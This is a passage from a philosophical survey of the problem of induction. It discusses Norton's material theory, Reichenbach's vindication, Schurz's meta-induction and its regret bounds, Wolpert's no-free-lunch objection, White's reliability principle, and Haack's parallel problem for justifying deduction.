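Norton now answers that scientists start with hypotheses. They may adopt a general claim provisionally, use it to draw conclusions from their observations, and look for independent support for it later, much as builders hold up an unfinished arch with a wooden frame until the stones support one another. If scientists don't find that support, they must give up the conclusions as well as the hypothesis. Norton's examples include early estimates of the distances to the planets. Ptolemy's followers assumed that the spheres carrying the planets were packed together without gaps. Nobody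 found independent support for this, so the assumption was given up along with the distances they had calculated from it. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets orbit the sun also yielded distances, and Newton's mechanics later gave it strong support.

This is a convincing account of how sciences grow, but it is less clear how the local assumptions are ever justified. Crispin Wright thinks that we can rationally trust some presuppositions without evidence. Jackson objects that if we merely hypothesise that a presupposition is true, we should merely hypothesise that our predictions are true. Suppose a scientist uses hypothesis A to support B, and then uses B to support A. She has learned that her observations support each hypothesis *if* the other is true, but it doesn't obviously follow that she may believe both.

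Julien Tricard made a similar point in a review of the book, arguing that a claim can support another only if it already has some support itself. Norton (2025) replied that science is full of claims that support one another without harm, and that if a general theory of support forbids this, the theory is probably at fault. His examples show that scientists reason this way, and most people will agree that they are right to. But a sceptic doubts that they are, so for her the reasoning in the examples also needs defending.

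Goodman's puzzle sharpens the difficulty. In a rival science, each general law could hold until midnight tonight and a different law afterwards. Bismuth would melt at 271°C today but not tomorrow, because all samples of an element would share one melting point before midnight and another after it. The claims of this science support one another just as ours do, and they fit every observation so far.

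Norton argues that such rivalries don't last. If new evidence favours one science even slightly, that science gains facts that can support further conclusions, and its competitor loses them. He thinks this is how critics of dowsing, the practice of searching for water with a rod, defeated its supporters over four centuries. But no evidence gathered before midnight can favour our science over the imaginary one, and we have to make predictions about tomorrow before then. Norton also holds that if evidence could never settle a question, the answer is probably a matter of convention. That doesn't apply here, because melting some bismuth tomorrow would settle the question.

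He could reply that nobody has any reason to take the rival seriously, because no known fact connects the melting point of bismuth with the date. This is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who accepts the rest of chemistry, but it doesn't help someone who doubts whether any of chemistry will hold tomorrow. In replies to commentators, accepted in August 2026, Norton acknowledges that there is no simple way to show that a mature science is secure. He says we have to check it part by part, like a huge building in which no two arches are the same. He adds that a scientist could become famous by exposing an unsupported element, so the long stability of a mature science is powerful evidence that it has none. This is a sensible local induction about scientists and their incentives, but it relies on their past behaviour and cannot rule out a change that begins at midnight.

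### Facts that nobody knows

De Grefte argues that the material theory is a form of externalism about justification, like Van Cleve's view, because the facts that make an induction good seem to do so whether or not anyone knows them. A person in the Stone Age who expected bread to nourish her may have made a good inference because of facts about digestion that nobody would discover for thousands of years. Externalists already had an answer to Hume, so De Grefte thinks externalism, rather than the absence of universal rules, may be what removes the problem.

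Norton rejects the label. He says his theory is about logic, meaning relations of support between statements, not about what people are entitled to believe. Someone who thinks justification requires awareness can add that a person must know the relevant facts, but this brings back Kelly's question of how that person came to know the first fact.

The distinction also affects an objection from Ruth Weintraub. Suppose bismuth is an element, but chemists have good reason to believe that it isn't. Weintraub finds it implausible that their samples would justify believing that all bismuth melts at 271°C. Norton agrees that the chemists could not justify the conclusion, but blames their mistaken beliefs, not the logic. Jackson worried about people who know no science and still infer that night will follow day. Norton declined to speculate about "scientifically ignorant" peoples, whom he considers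 a philosopher's invention. Yet people made that inference successfully long before they had any astronomy, and it would be odd if a theory of induction didn't cover whether they were entitled to it.

The gambler may be in their position. If her coin has two heads and metal will keep its shape tomorrow, on Norton's theory her twenty heads support a twenty-first. But if she has never looked at both sides, she can't tell her situation from that of someone on a lucky run with a fair coin, whose twenty heads are no evidence about the next toss.

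## Induction as the best available method of prediction

Even if the gambler can't tell a two-headed coin from a lucky run, she still has to bet. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought she could have a good reason to use induction without having any reason to believe it would work. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he accepted Hume's argument and did not try to show that her predictions were likely to be true. He argued instead that if any method can achieve the aim of induction, induction can.

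### Validation and vindication

Philosophers usually describe this approach using a distinction Salmon borrowed from Herbert Feigl, between validating a rule by other accepted rules and vindicating it as a good means to some end. The gambler might validate her prediction by citing the rule of projecting observed frequencies, and validate that rule by citing a more general one. Eventually she reaches a basic rule that she can't validate, but Feigl thought she could still vindicate it.

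Both options in Ayer's dilemma are ways of deriving a conclusion about the coin. A vindication concerns only the relation between a rule and a purpose, so it includes no conclusion about the coin. Someone might be able to work out that relation by mathematics alone.

Reichenbach compared the gambler to a patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but does know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". This is a reason to operate, though a weaker one than knowing the operation will succeed.

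### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach held that the aim of induction is to find limiting frequencies. As someone keeps tossing a coin, the proportion of heads may approach a limit *p*, which means that for any margin, however small, the proportion eventually comes within that margin of *p* and stays there. Reichenbach's rule, often called the straight rule, is to estimate the limit as the proportion observed so far. He called each estimate a "posit", something a person treats as true in the way she places a bet.

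His argument has three steps:

1. The sequence of tosses either has a limiting frequency or does not.
2. If it has one, the observed proportion eventually stays as close to the limit as anyone could wish. This is just the definition of a limit. The straight rule's estimates *are* the observed proportions, so they do the same.
3. If it has none, there is nothing to find, so every method fails.

The straight rule will therefore find the limit if any method can. Reichenbach assumed nothing about how coins behave, so his argument isn't circular.

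However, the third step holds only because he defined success so narrowly. Somebody could still predict well in a world without limiting frequencies. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times and tails eight times, with each run continuing to be twice as long as the last. The proportion of heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so it has no limit, but anyone who noticed the doubling could predict every toss. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) recounts a similar point Wesley Salmon made about an oracle who knows the future in a disorderly world.

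Reichenbach also compared someone who uses induction to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. The man doesn't know whether there are any fish, but he should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's objection that this assumes casting the net has no downside. For example, a gambler who loses money on each wrong prediction might do better not to bet.

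### Rival rules and the short run

Infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit whenever there is one. Adding a correction to the observed proportion produces such a rule, provided the correction shrinks to zero as the tosses accumulate. For example, a rule might subtract 20/*n* from the proportion after *n* tosses, counting any negative result as zero. After twenty heads in twenty tosses, this rule's estimate is 0. After 2,000 heads in 2,000 tosses it is 0.99, and in the long run it agrees with the straight rule. With a suitable correction, someone could defend any estimate after twenty heads.

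Reichenbach knew about these rules and answered that the straight rule is easier to handle and carries the smallest risk. It is easier to handle, but that is not evidence that its estimates are close to the limit. To show that it carries the smallest risk, he would need to know something about where the limit is likely to be, and he had given up trying to show that.

Salmon and Laurence BonJour both raised a related objection, that people need predictions in the short run. Any finite run of tosses is compatible with any limit, because a coin that lands heads on the first million tosses could land tails on every later one. There is also no particular toss by which the straight rule must be close to the limit, so someone who will make only a thousand bets in her life gets no guarantee about any of them.

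Formal learning theorists such as Kevin Kelly try to narrow the choice of rules by adding further aims, like changing one's mind as seldom as possible. Suppose the question is whether a coin will ever land tails. Someone who answers "never" until she sees a tail will change her mind at most once. Someone who begins by expecting a tail must eventually switch to "never" if she sees only heads, or she will never reach the truth about a coin that always lands heads. If a tail then appears, she has to change her mind a second time. So it is more efficient to expect heads until a tail turns up.

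This is an advantage, but it depends on the question. If someone asks whether the coin will ever fail to land "hails", the same reasoning favours expecting hails, which means tails after the tenth toss. A person can also change their mind rarely and still be wrong about the next toss.

### Why no single method is always best

A stronger vindication would show that induction predicts at least as well as any other method on every sequence. In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that this is impossible for methods that must predict "heads" or "tails" on each toss of a coin. For any such method, there is a sequence in which each toss lands opposite to what the method predicts given the earlier results, so the method is wrong every time.

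Against the majority method, this recipe produces the alternating sequence tail, head, tail, head and so on, on which counter-induction is always right.

More sophisticated methods have defeating sequences too. If a computer can carry out a method, another computer can run the same program and output the opposite of each prediction, which predicts the defeating sequence perfectly. So for every computable method there is a sequence on which it always fails and some other method always succeeds.

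Reichenbach considered the possibility that a soothsayer might outperform induction. He replied that people could find this out only by induction, from the soothsayer's record. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that this uses induction at a different level, on methods instead of events. The soothsayer could still predict the weather better than someone who extrapolates from past weather, but someone who applies induction to the records of methods might keep up with the soothsayer by copying her predictions.

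### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, turned this suggestion into a theorem using machine-learning results on how to combine the advice of several experts. He distinguishes ordinary induction about events, which he calls "object-induction", from meta-induction, which makes predictions by weighting the available prediction methods according to their past success.

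For a coin, it works as follows:

1. Before each toss, every method in the pool announces a number between 0 and 1 as its forecast of heads.
2. The meta-inductivist looks at these forecasts and announces a weighted average of them.
3. The coin lands. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the result is heads and 0.2 if it is tails. The loss is 1 minus the score.
4. The meta-inductivist adds up each method's score so far. A method with total score *S* gets a weight proportional to e^(η*S*), and she uses the new weights for the next toss.

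The number η determines how strongly the weights respond to success. If there are *m* methods and the meta-inductivist knows there will be *n* rounds, a good choice is η = √(8 ln *m*/*n*). With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136. A method 10 points ahead of another then has about 3.9 times the other's weight, and one 50 points ahead has nearly 900 times.

The theorem limits the meta-inductivist's regret, which is how far she falls behind the best method in the pool. The standard proof tracks the total weight of all the methods. We can start each weight at 1 and multiply it by e^(−η × loss) after every round without changing the weighted averages.

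- After *n* rounds, the total weight is at least the weight of the best method, which is e^(−η*L*), where *L* is that method's total loss.
- Whenever the meta-inductivist has a large loss, methods with a lot of weight must have done badly too, so the total weight shrinks. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding implies that if her total loss is *M*, the total weight after *n* rounds is at most *m* × e^(−η*M* + *n*η²/8).
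- Combining the two gives *M* − *L* ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8. With the choice of η above, the right-hand side equals √(*n* ln *m*/2).

Dividing by *n* gives a maximum regret of √(ln *m*/(2*n*)) per round. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist trails the best method by at most about 34 points in total, or 0.034 per round. If she doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, she can recalculate η as she goes. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) gives a bound for that version, which comes to about 0.068 per round here.

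These limits hold for every possible sequence of tosses, including one chosen by a demon. They also hold if one of the methods is a genuine clairvoyant, because the meta-inductivist soon gives nearly all the weight to the clairvoyant's forecasts. The number of methods matters little. With a million methods instead of ten, the limit for 1,000 rounds rises only to 0.083. The number of rounds matters more. With ten methods and only twenty tosses, the limit is 0.24 per toss, so the guarantee is weak for a gambler who has seen only twenty heads.

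### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires the loss in each round to lie within fixed limits, here 0 and 1. Without limits, a single disastrous round could cancel any advantage. The loss must also be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the separate losses, and this is why the meta-inductivist gains from averaging.

Always copying the most successful method so far doesn't work. Suppose the pool contains one method that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails, and the imitator copies the first when they are tied. On the sequence tail, head, tail, head, she copies heads before each tail and tails before each head, so she is always wrong, while each method is right half the time. On the same sequence, a meta-inductivist whose weights are tuned for 1,000 rounds always predicts a value close to 0.5 and scores about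 0.49 per toss.

Someone who must answer "heads" or "tails" can't average in this way, and Putnam's construction applies to her. Schurz proposes that in such cases a group of meta-inductivists divide their answers roughly in proportion to the weights. The guarantee then covers the group's average score but not each member's.

The methods must also be accessible, meaning that the meta-inductivist knows their forecasts and their records. She can't match the success of a clairvoyant she doesn't know about. And if every accessible method predicts badly, the best of them will too. Schurz therefore claims only that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable.

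Finally, the pool of methods must be finite. Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, proved that meta-induction no longer works against infinitely many rival predictors. A large finite pool illustrates the problem. For 1,000 tosses, suppose there is one method for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and each method predicts its own sequence whatever happens. One method will be right every time. But at every toss, methods with equal weight split evenly on the next result, so the meta-inductivist always forecasts 0.5 and trails the perfect method by half a point per toss.

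According to Bakshi, Schurz replies that human minds are finite, so nobody ever has infinitely many methods to consider. That is reasonable, but people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that covers an expanding pool of methods. Schurz has extended his theorem to pools that grow over time. The formula above suggests that the regret per round still shrinks to zero if the logarithm of the number of methods increases more slowly than the number of rounds.

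Another option is to admit an infinite list of methods and give them unequal starting weights, such as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The meta-inductivist can then keep up with every method on the list in the long run, but the guarantee is weaker for methods that start with less weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for an idealised form of Ray Solomonoff's predictor. It holds for every sequence of observations, and how far the predictor can fall short of a rival depends on how much information the rival has about the sequence. This goes some way towards answering Arnold, but someone has to choose the starting weights, which is much like choosing a prior.

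### Wolpert's objection

Schurz's result is compatible with David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, under which all methods have the same expected success if all sequences are equally likely. Wolpert (2021) explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that his theorem compares the average success of methods taken separately, while Schurz's result compares their success on the same sequence. One method can do much better than another on a few sequences and slightly worse on many, yet have the same average. Wolpert calls this type of advantage a head-to-head distinction.

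He denies that such an advantage solves Hume's problem. In standard Bayesian decision theory, a person should choose the method with the highest expected score by her own probabilities, regardless of how far it might fall behind a rival on a particular sequence.

Wolpert adds that for any method of choosing between predictors by their records, there are priors under which it does worse than guessing while the opposite method does better. In the imitator example, doing the opposite would have been right every time. Schurz can answer that his pool may include other methods that work by examining records. If "do the opposite of the imitator" is in the pool, the meta-inductivist will soon follow it.

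*The No Free Lunch Theorem* replies that a prior which treats all sequences as equally likely gives zero probability to every infinite sequence on which meta-induction has an advantage. Adopting this prior therefore rules out in advance the worlds in which any intelligent method could help. Wolpert says that his theorem doesn't assume this prior, since it also holds when we average over all possible priors. Schurz answers that averaging over priors with equal weight is just another way of treating all sequences as equally likely.

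Wolpert is right that a person who trusts her own prior doesn't need Schurz's guarantee. But Hume's problem arises because she can't justify her prior. Someone in that position can reasonably want a method that never falls far behind the alternatives. This is a preference about risk, not a belief about the coin, so neither horn of Ayer's dilemma rules it out.

### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

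The theorem alone doesn't favour ordinary induction, since a soothsayer with a better record would get more weight. Schurz therefore adds that inductive methods have so far been more successful than non-inductive ones, so the meta-inductivist gives them more weight, and it is reasonable to go on favouring them.

This resembles the track-record argument that Max Black and David Papineau defended, but Schurz doesn't conclude that induction will succeed. He relies on the past record only because the theorem gives him an independent reason to choose methods by their records. If it does, the second step is not circular.

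In a second article with the same main title (2020), Tom Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz comes "remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction. But he thinks the second step needs a stronger premise than Schurz states, namely that induction has been so much more successful than its rivals that the meta-inductivist's forecast nearly matches induction's. Suppose there are ten methods and 1,000 rounds, and ordinary induction is 10 points ahead of the other nine, which are tied. Ordinary induction then has only about 30 per cent of the weight. If it predicts heads and the others all predict tails, the meta-inductivist forecasts heads at 0.30. With a lead of 50 points, ordinary induction has about 99 per cent of the weight, and the two forecasts almost agree.

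Sterkenburg also argues that this justifies using ordinary induction only for now. If it started to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would start to abandon it. Schurz accepts that his justification depends on the evidence so far, and notes that scientific theories do too. He takes more seriously the complaint that it covers only the next event. He responds by letting methods compete at predicting distant events as well, so that a good record can support a general assumption such as exchangeability. He concedes that laws meant to hold forever need further principles, because success in prediction can't establish such laws.

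In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) denies that this gives ordinary induction any justification, even for a single prediction. If a careful scientist and someone flipping a coin happen to make the same forecast, the scientist's good method doesn't make coin-flipping a good method on that occasion. Henderson thinks justification can pass from one method to another only if we have a good reason to expect them to agree, such as a similarity in how they work. Meta-induction does well by drawing on the success of other methods, whereas ordinary induction, if it succeeds, does so because the world is uniform in some respects.

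Her example shows that a *method* doesn't become justified by agreeing with a better one. But the gambler may not need a justification for ordinary induction. If meta-induction gives a forecast of 0.99 for heads, she can bet on heads for that reason alone.

Bakshi asks how anyone can identify ordinary induction in order to check its record. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested using Norton's material theory to pick out good inductions in each field. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory conflicts with meta-induction. Norton approves of Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride because of what chemists knew about crystals, but a meta-inductivist would have had no record of success to justify trusting it.

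Bakshi's other objection is that many methods have the same record as ordinary induction but will make different predictions later. One of them predicts heads for the first twenty tosses and tails from then on. After twenty heads, it has the same score as the method that always predicts heads. If these are the only two methods in the pool, the meta-inductivist forecasts 0.5 for the twenty-first toss. Schurz answers that nobody has ever used methods like this, so they have no actual record. That explains why people ignore them, but we can work out how they would have scored, and the theorem gives no reason to leave them out.

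People can also dispute the records. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, argues that a meta-inductivist can't begin by leaving open whether clairvoyance works and then reject it because it conflicts with ordinary induction. Schurz replies that the meta-inductivist rejects it because clairvoyants have a poor record. This is a good reply where anyone can check the forecasts, as with tomorrow's weather. For an ancient prophecy, though, historians have to decide whether to believe the witnesses, and they rely partly on experience of how often such witnesses have been right.

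A final difficulty is that Schurz's guarantee gives the gambler no reason to think that heads is more likely than tails on the next toss. Suppose she follows meta-induction for 1,000 rounds but bets on tails at the twenty-first toss, whatever the weights are. She can lose at most one extra point by doing this, so she will still trail the best of ten methods by no more than about 35 points instead of 34. She could make the same exception at any other toss and keep almost the same guarantee. Schurz has still given her a good reason to adopt meta-induction as a long-term policy, and his guarantee covers finite runs, which Reichenbach's did not.

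## What a justification must do, and whether deduction meets the standard

Schurz can't give the gambler a reason to think that her next forecast will be right. Whether she needs one depends on what a justification has to do. Papineau and a sceptic could agree that every argument for the reliability of induction is circular and still disagree about whether the gambler is justified in expecting heads.

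### White's reliability principle

Hume's dilemma shows at most that nobody has a non-circular argument for induction, so a sceptic needs another premise to conclude that nobody is justified in relying on it. White argues in *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* that some versions of the sceptical argument rest on assumptions that don't hold up when examined. The version he finds most disturbing uses the reliability principle, which Schurz quotes and accepts in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. Under this principle, a person who has reached a belief P by certain methods or rules, and who considers whether they are reliable, is justified in believing P only if she is justified in believing that they are reliable.

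For example, a woman driving a borrowed car sees from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full. Her passenger asks whether the gauge works. It would be absurd for her to answer, "I have no idea, but we have half a tank."

The gambler seems to be in a similar position once she has read Hume and asked herself whether induction is reliable. According to White's sceptic, she can't justifiably believe it is reliable without using induction, and using induction can't justify that belief either. The reliability principle then implies that she isn't justified in expecting heads. White accepts the principle and tries to escape the dilemma with his claim that most sequences are friendly to induction.

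The principle requires the gambler to be justified in believing that induction is reliable, but it doesn't require her to have an *argument* for that belief. The sceptic has to add that only a non-circular argument could justify it. Crispin Wright denies this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks people have an "entitlement" to hold certain principles, including the uniformity principle, without basing them on an argument. In a note to *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction*, Cariani raises the possibility that people have a default justification for the results of the principle of indifference, even if they have none for the results of induction. Anyone who takes up this suggestion has to explain why the results of indifference have a default justification and those of induction don't.

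The principle also applies only to people who have considered the question. A child who has never wondered whether induction is reliable may be justified in expecting bread to nourish her, but may lose that justification if she reads Hume. The driver's situation changes in a similar way when her passenger asks about the gauge, so this is less odd than it sounds.

### The externalist reply

Pollock (1984) calls traditional theories of justification "internalist" because they make justification depend entirely on a person's beliefs and on states such as perception and memory. Externalists think facts outside her mind matter too, above all whether her method is reliable. Van Cleve and Papineau relied on externalism in their answers to Hume.

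White's principle doesn't apply to people who have never considered whether their methods are reliable, so it allows that small children know things without having any opinion about their methods, as externalists often point out. A stronger objection concerns an adult who looks at a table and asks herself whether her eyesight is reliable. She can touch the table, ask a friend or recall earlier occasions when her eyes were right, but each of these checks relies on her senses or her memory. If circular support never counts, White's principle implies that she isn't justified in believing there is a table in front of her, and most people would give up the principle before accepting that.

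Externalists can also explain the fuel gauge differently. The driver knows that gauges in old cars often stick, so she has a positive reason for doubt. Externalists can accept that a person loses her justification when she has evidence against her method. Hume argues only that the gambler can't establish that induction is reliable, and gives her no evidence that it is unreliable.

It is hard to find an example that would let us decide between these explanations. We could imagine a sealed box that displays a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and a person who has no evidence about how well it works. She shouldn't trust it, which seems to support White. But she knows from experience that most boxes can't forecast the weather, so an externalist can say that she has evidence that this one can't either. Anyone we can easily imagine already has plenty of inductive knowledge, and we can't tell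 how much our verdict depends on it.

The main objection to externalism is that it makes justification depend on a fact that nobody can check without using induction. Schurz thinks this is a very serious drawback, because counter-induction or divinely guided clairvoyance could, at least in principle, be justified in the same way. If two gamblers use different methods, telling them that the one with the reliable method is justified doesn't help either predict the next toss.

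An externalist must also decide which uses of a method count towards its reliability. If future uses count, whether the gambler is justified today depends partly on what happens after today. If only past uses count, we can check the record, but induction could have a perfect record and still fail from now on. If reliability is instead the method's present tendency to succeed, we face Hume's question again of why a tendency that has lasted until now should last until the next toss.

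### Achilles and the Tortoise

White's principle mentions "methods or rules" of any kind, so it applies to deduction too. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, had written about a difficulty in justifying deduction in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines a conversation after their famous race. The Tortoise picks out two steps from a proof by Euclid, and the conclusion drawn from them:

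- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of a triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook.
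2. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise answers that this is a further claim, which someone might fail to see. They call it D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well.
3. Achilles announces that logic will now take the Tortoise by the throat and force it to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

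When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

In an introduction with the same title as the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied immediately to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, surveys several readings, including Gilbert Ryle's, on which drawing an inference is a matter of knowing *how* to do something. The Tortoise can collect any number of truths about inference and still lack this skill, as someone might memorise a book about swimming and be unable to swim.

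Achilles is wrong to agree that he needs C. A and B already entail Z, and if C had to be added to them, then D would have to be added to A, B and C for the same reason. Someone might defend induction in the same way. In stage 5 of his 1972 proof, Ayer required an extra premise to connect the first twenty tosses with the next one. But if every inference needed a premise stating that its conclusion follows, no deduction would ever be complete. Perhaps the gambler, like Euclid's reader, needs only a rule that she is prepared to use.

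This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to induction merely because it needs something besides its premises. But the two cases still differ. C adds no information about the triangle, because A and B can't be true while Z is false. "If heads twenty times, then heads next" does add information about the coin, and it may be false.

### Haack's dilemma for deduction

Carroll's Tortoise might show only that arguments don't work on someone who refuses to draw conclusions. In *The Justification of Deduction*, the philosopher Susan Haack (1976) asks whether deduction has a justification at all, even for people who use it. She notes that both defenders and critics of induction tend to assume that deduction needs no justification or can easily get one, and she argues that deduction faces problems like those of induction. The table compares the two dilemmas.

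| | Using a deductive argument | Using an inductive argument |
|---|---|---|
| To justify induction | Too strong, because it would show that induction always leads from truths to truths | Circular |
| To justify deduction | Circular | Too weak, because it would show only that deduction usually does so |

The circularity in the lower row is easy to see in *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Varzi goes through Haack's example in a review of *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, the book that reprints her article. Logicians define the simplest kind of "if A then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. A defence of the rule might therefore run: suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true; if they are both true, then by the definition B is true; so B is true. The last step itself uses *modus ponens*.

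This argument is rule-circular but not premise-circular, like the track-record argument for induction. Haack objects, as Salmon did to that argument, that affirming the consequent can get the same support. She calls this fallacy, which infers A from B and "if A then B", "modus morons". Someone could defend it like this:

1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true. (It is true anyway, by line 1.)
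3. By the definition, if A is true, then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
4. So A is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct, and line 4 does not follow from them, because inferring it repeats the fallacy. But we can't use that to explain why this defence is worse than the one for *modus ponens*, since the question was which of the two rules is valid.

We have good reason to reject affirming the consequent, because we can see it fail. Take the argument that if a coin has two heads, it will land heads; this coin landed heads; so it has two heads. Whenever an ordinary coin lands heads, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. We know of no such everyday counterexample to *modus ponens*, but that shows only that it hasn't failed yet. To conclude that it never will, we need either induction or the circular argument from the definition.

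The British philosopher Michael Dummett denied that justifying induction and justifying deduction are parallel problems. He distinguished a "suasive" argument, which is meant to persuade people, from an "explanatory" one, which is meant to show why something they already believe is true. He thought induction needs a suasive argument, while deduction needs only an explanatory one, which can be circular without harm. Varzi reports Haack's reply that the fact that we already believe in deduction doesn't justify it, or else every universally held belief would be justified. So we still need persuading, and a circular explanation can't persuade us, because it would work equally well for the bad rule.

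Dummett is right that an explanation can be useful to people who have no doubts. But Papineau defends the track-record argument in the same way. If circular explanations are good enough for deduction, Dummett needs a reason for holding induction to a higher standard.

### Using each to support the other

In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber (2017) tries to avoid both circles by justifying each type of reasoning with the other. He begins with the inferences that follow the rules of classical logic and whose premises and conclusions we have been able to check. Each has had a false premise or a true conclusion. He concludes by induction that the same is true of every inference that follows those rules. This conclusion avoids the weakness Haack feared because it is about what deduction *always* does. It leaves out only the claim that deduction *must* preserve truth, and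 we couldn't observe that necessity in any instance without relying on deduction.

Huber's argument also rules out affirming the consequent. He assumes that for every rule we have tested and know to go beyond classical logic, we can give a counterexample, with true premises and a false conclusion. He then infers by induction that all rules that go beyond classical logic have counterexamples.

To justify induction, Huber uses a deductive proof about a rule that infers "all Fs are G" unless we know of an F that isn't G. He supposes that we eventually learn every relevant fact and never forget any. If a generalisation is true, no exception will ever turn up, so the rule will always support it. If it is false, an exception will eventually turn up, and the rule will reject it from then on. So the rule eventually settles on all the true generalisations and no false ones. Until then it is extremely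 bold, since it supports both "all Fs are G" and "no Fs are G" before anyone has seen an F.

Huber argues that this isn't circular, because the two arguments serve different aims. One aim is to reason in a way that in fact preserves truth, and the other is to settle eventually on the right generalisations. He thinks that asking whether a method is justified makes no sense until we name an aim.

He is right that neither conclusion appears among the premises of the other argument. But someone who doubts induction will not be reassured about deduction. The deductive proof shows that she will stop believing deduction never fails if she discovers a failure, but not that she is right to believe it now. It also doesn't show the gambler what to expect from the next toss, only that she will give up "this coin always lands heads" if she sees a tail.

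### Differences between deduction and induction

The most obvious difference is that a valid deduction can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, while induction sometimes does. But a false prediction needn't count against induction. Bertrand Russell, whose view Sankey examines in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, stated the principle in terms of probability. On his version, the more often we find A with B, and never without it, the more probable it is that they will go together next time. Someone who had seen only white swans could have been right that all swans were *probably* white, even though some are black. By this standard, induction would be defective only if its conclusions were not probable.

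The difference between what deduction and induction guarantee also doesn't settle whether we are justified in trusting them. *Modus ponens* never leads from truth to falsehood, but White's principle concerns whether a person who has asked about this is justified in believing it. If she relies on the fact alone, she is reasoning like an externalist, and externalists defend induction in the same way.

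A better reason to treat deduction as special is that someone who accepts A and B but denies Z contradicts herself, whereas someone who expects a tail after twenty heads does not. This explains what is wrong with denying Z, but the Tortoise only declines to accept it. We also have to recognise that contradictions can't be true, and it is hard to see how anyone could argue for that without already relying on it.

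Defenders of deduction can add that the sceptic relies on it too, since Ayer's dilemma is a deductive argument and anyone who finds it convincing has already trusted deduction. This makes deduction awkward for her to reject, but doesn't justify it. If deduction fails White's test, then by his principle a person who has considered the matter isn't justified in believing the dilemma's conclusion either. The sceptic could answer that she is only using her opponents' standards to show that those standards lead to problems. She can do that without believing anything, but then she can't also claim to have established that induction is unjustified.

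### What each answer commits people to

Suppose Haack is right that nobody has a non-circular argument for *modus ponens*. Someone who has read her article and goes on using the rule has considered whether it is reliable. There are two ways to hold that this reader is still justified in what she infers.

One response is that a person can be justified in believing that *modus ponens* is reliable without having a non-circular argument for it. White's principle can then stand, and deduction and induction may both rest on something that people accept without argument. Russell took this view. He regarded the principle of induction as self-evident, like the law that nothing can be both true and false, although he admitted that it is less self-evident than some other logical principles. Wright's entitlements and Huemer's a priori priors also belong here, as does Carnap's view, which based the axioms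 of inductive logic on intuitive judgements about which inductions are valid. Huber points out that this made Carnap's reasons for the axioms both synthetic and a priori, although Carnap had long denied that any truths were both.

Salmon objected that relying on unjustified postulates makes scientific method "a matter of faith". To answer him, supporters of this view need a test that admits induction and excludes counter-induction without using either. Self-evidence can be that test only if we know what is supposed to be evident. Sankey argues that if "probability" in Russell's principle of induction means only how strongly people believe something, the principle is about minds and gives no reason to expect a white swan. If "probability" means how often things happen, the principle is about the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could find it self-evident.

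The other way is to say that she is justified in using the rule without being justified in believing that it is reliable. White's principle is then false, and the standard behind the sceptic's argument was too high. Van Cleve and Papineau need this answer, at least for people who have read Hume. Norton needs it too if De Grefte is right that Norton's theory is a form of externalism. Strawson, who thought that conforming to our usual standards is all the justification there is, would also reject the demand. Haack's argument is the best evidence for this position, because it supplies the example that the fuel gauge and the sealed box could not. But rejecting the principle doesn't show that induction is justified, since a counter-inductivist can reject it too.

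Anyone who thinks that induction has a special defect must reject Haack's parallel and explain what makes deduction acceptable. Popper most plainly needs deduction to be acceptable, because his method of refutation uses *modus tollens*. Howson needs it too, because he presents probability as a logic of consistency and compares it to deductive logic. Reichenbach and Schurz also need it, because they rely on mathematical proofs.

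Schurz has a further problem, because he keeps White's principle but argues only that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable. Under that principle, a gambler who has considered whether meta-induction is reliable, and has no justification for thinking it is, isn't justified in *believing* its forecasts. Schurz can show at most that she is justified in betting on them.

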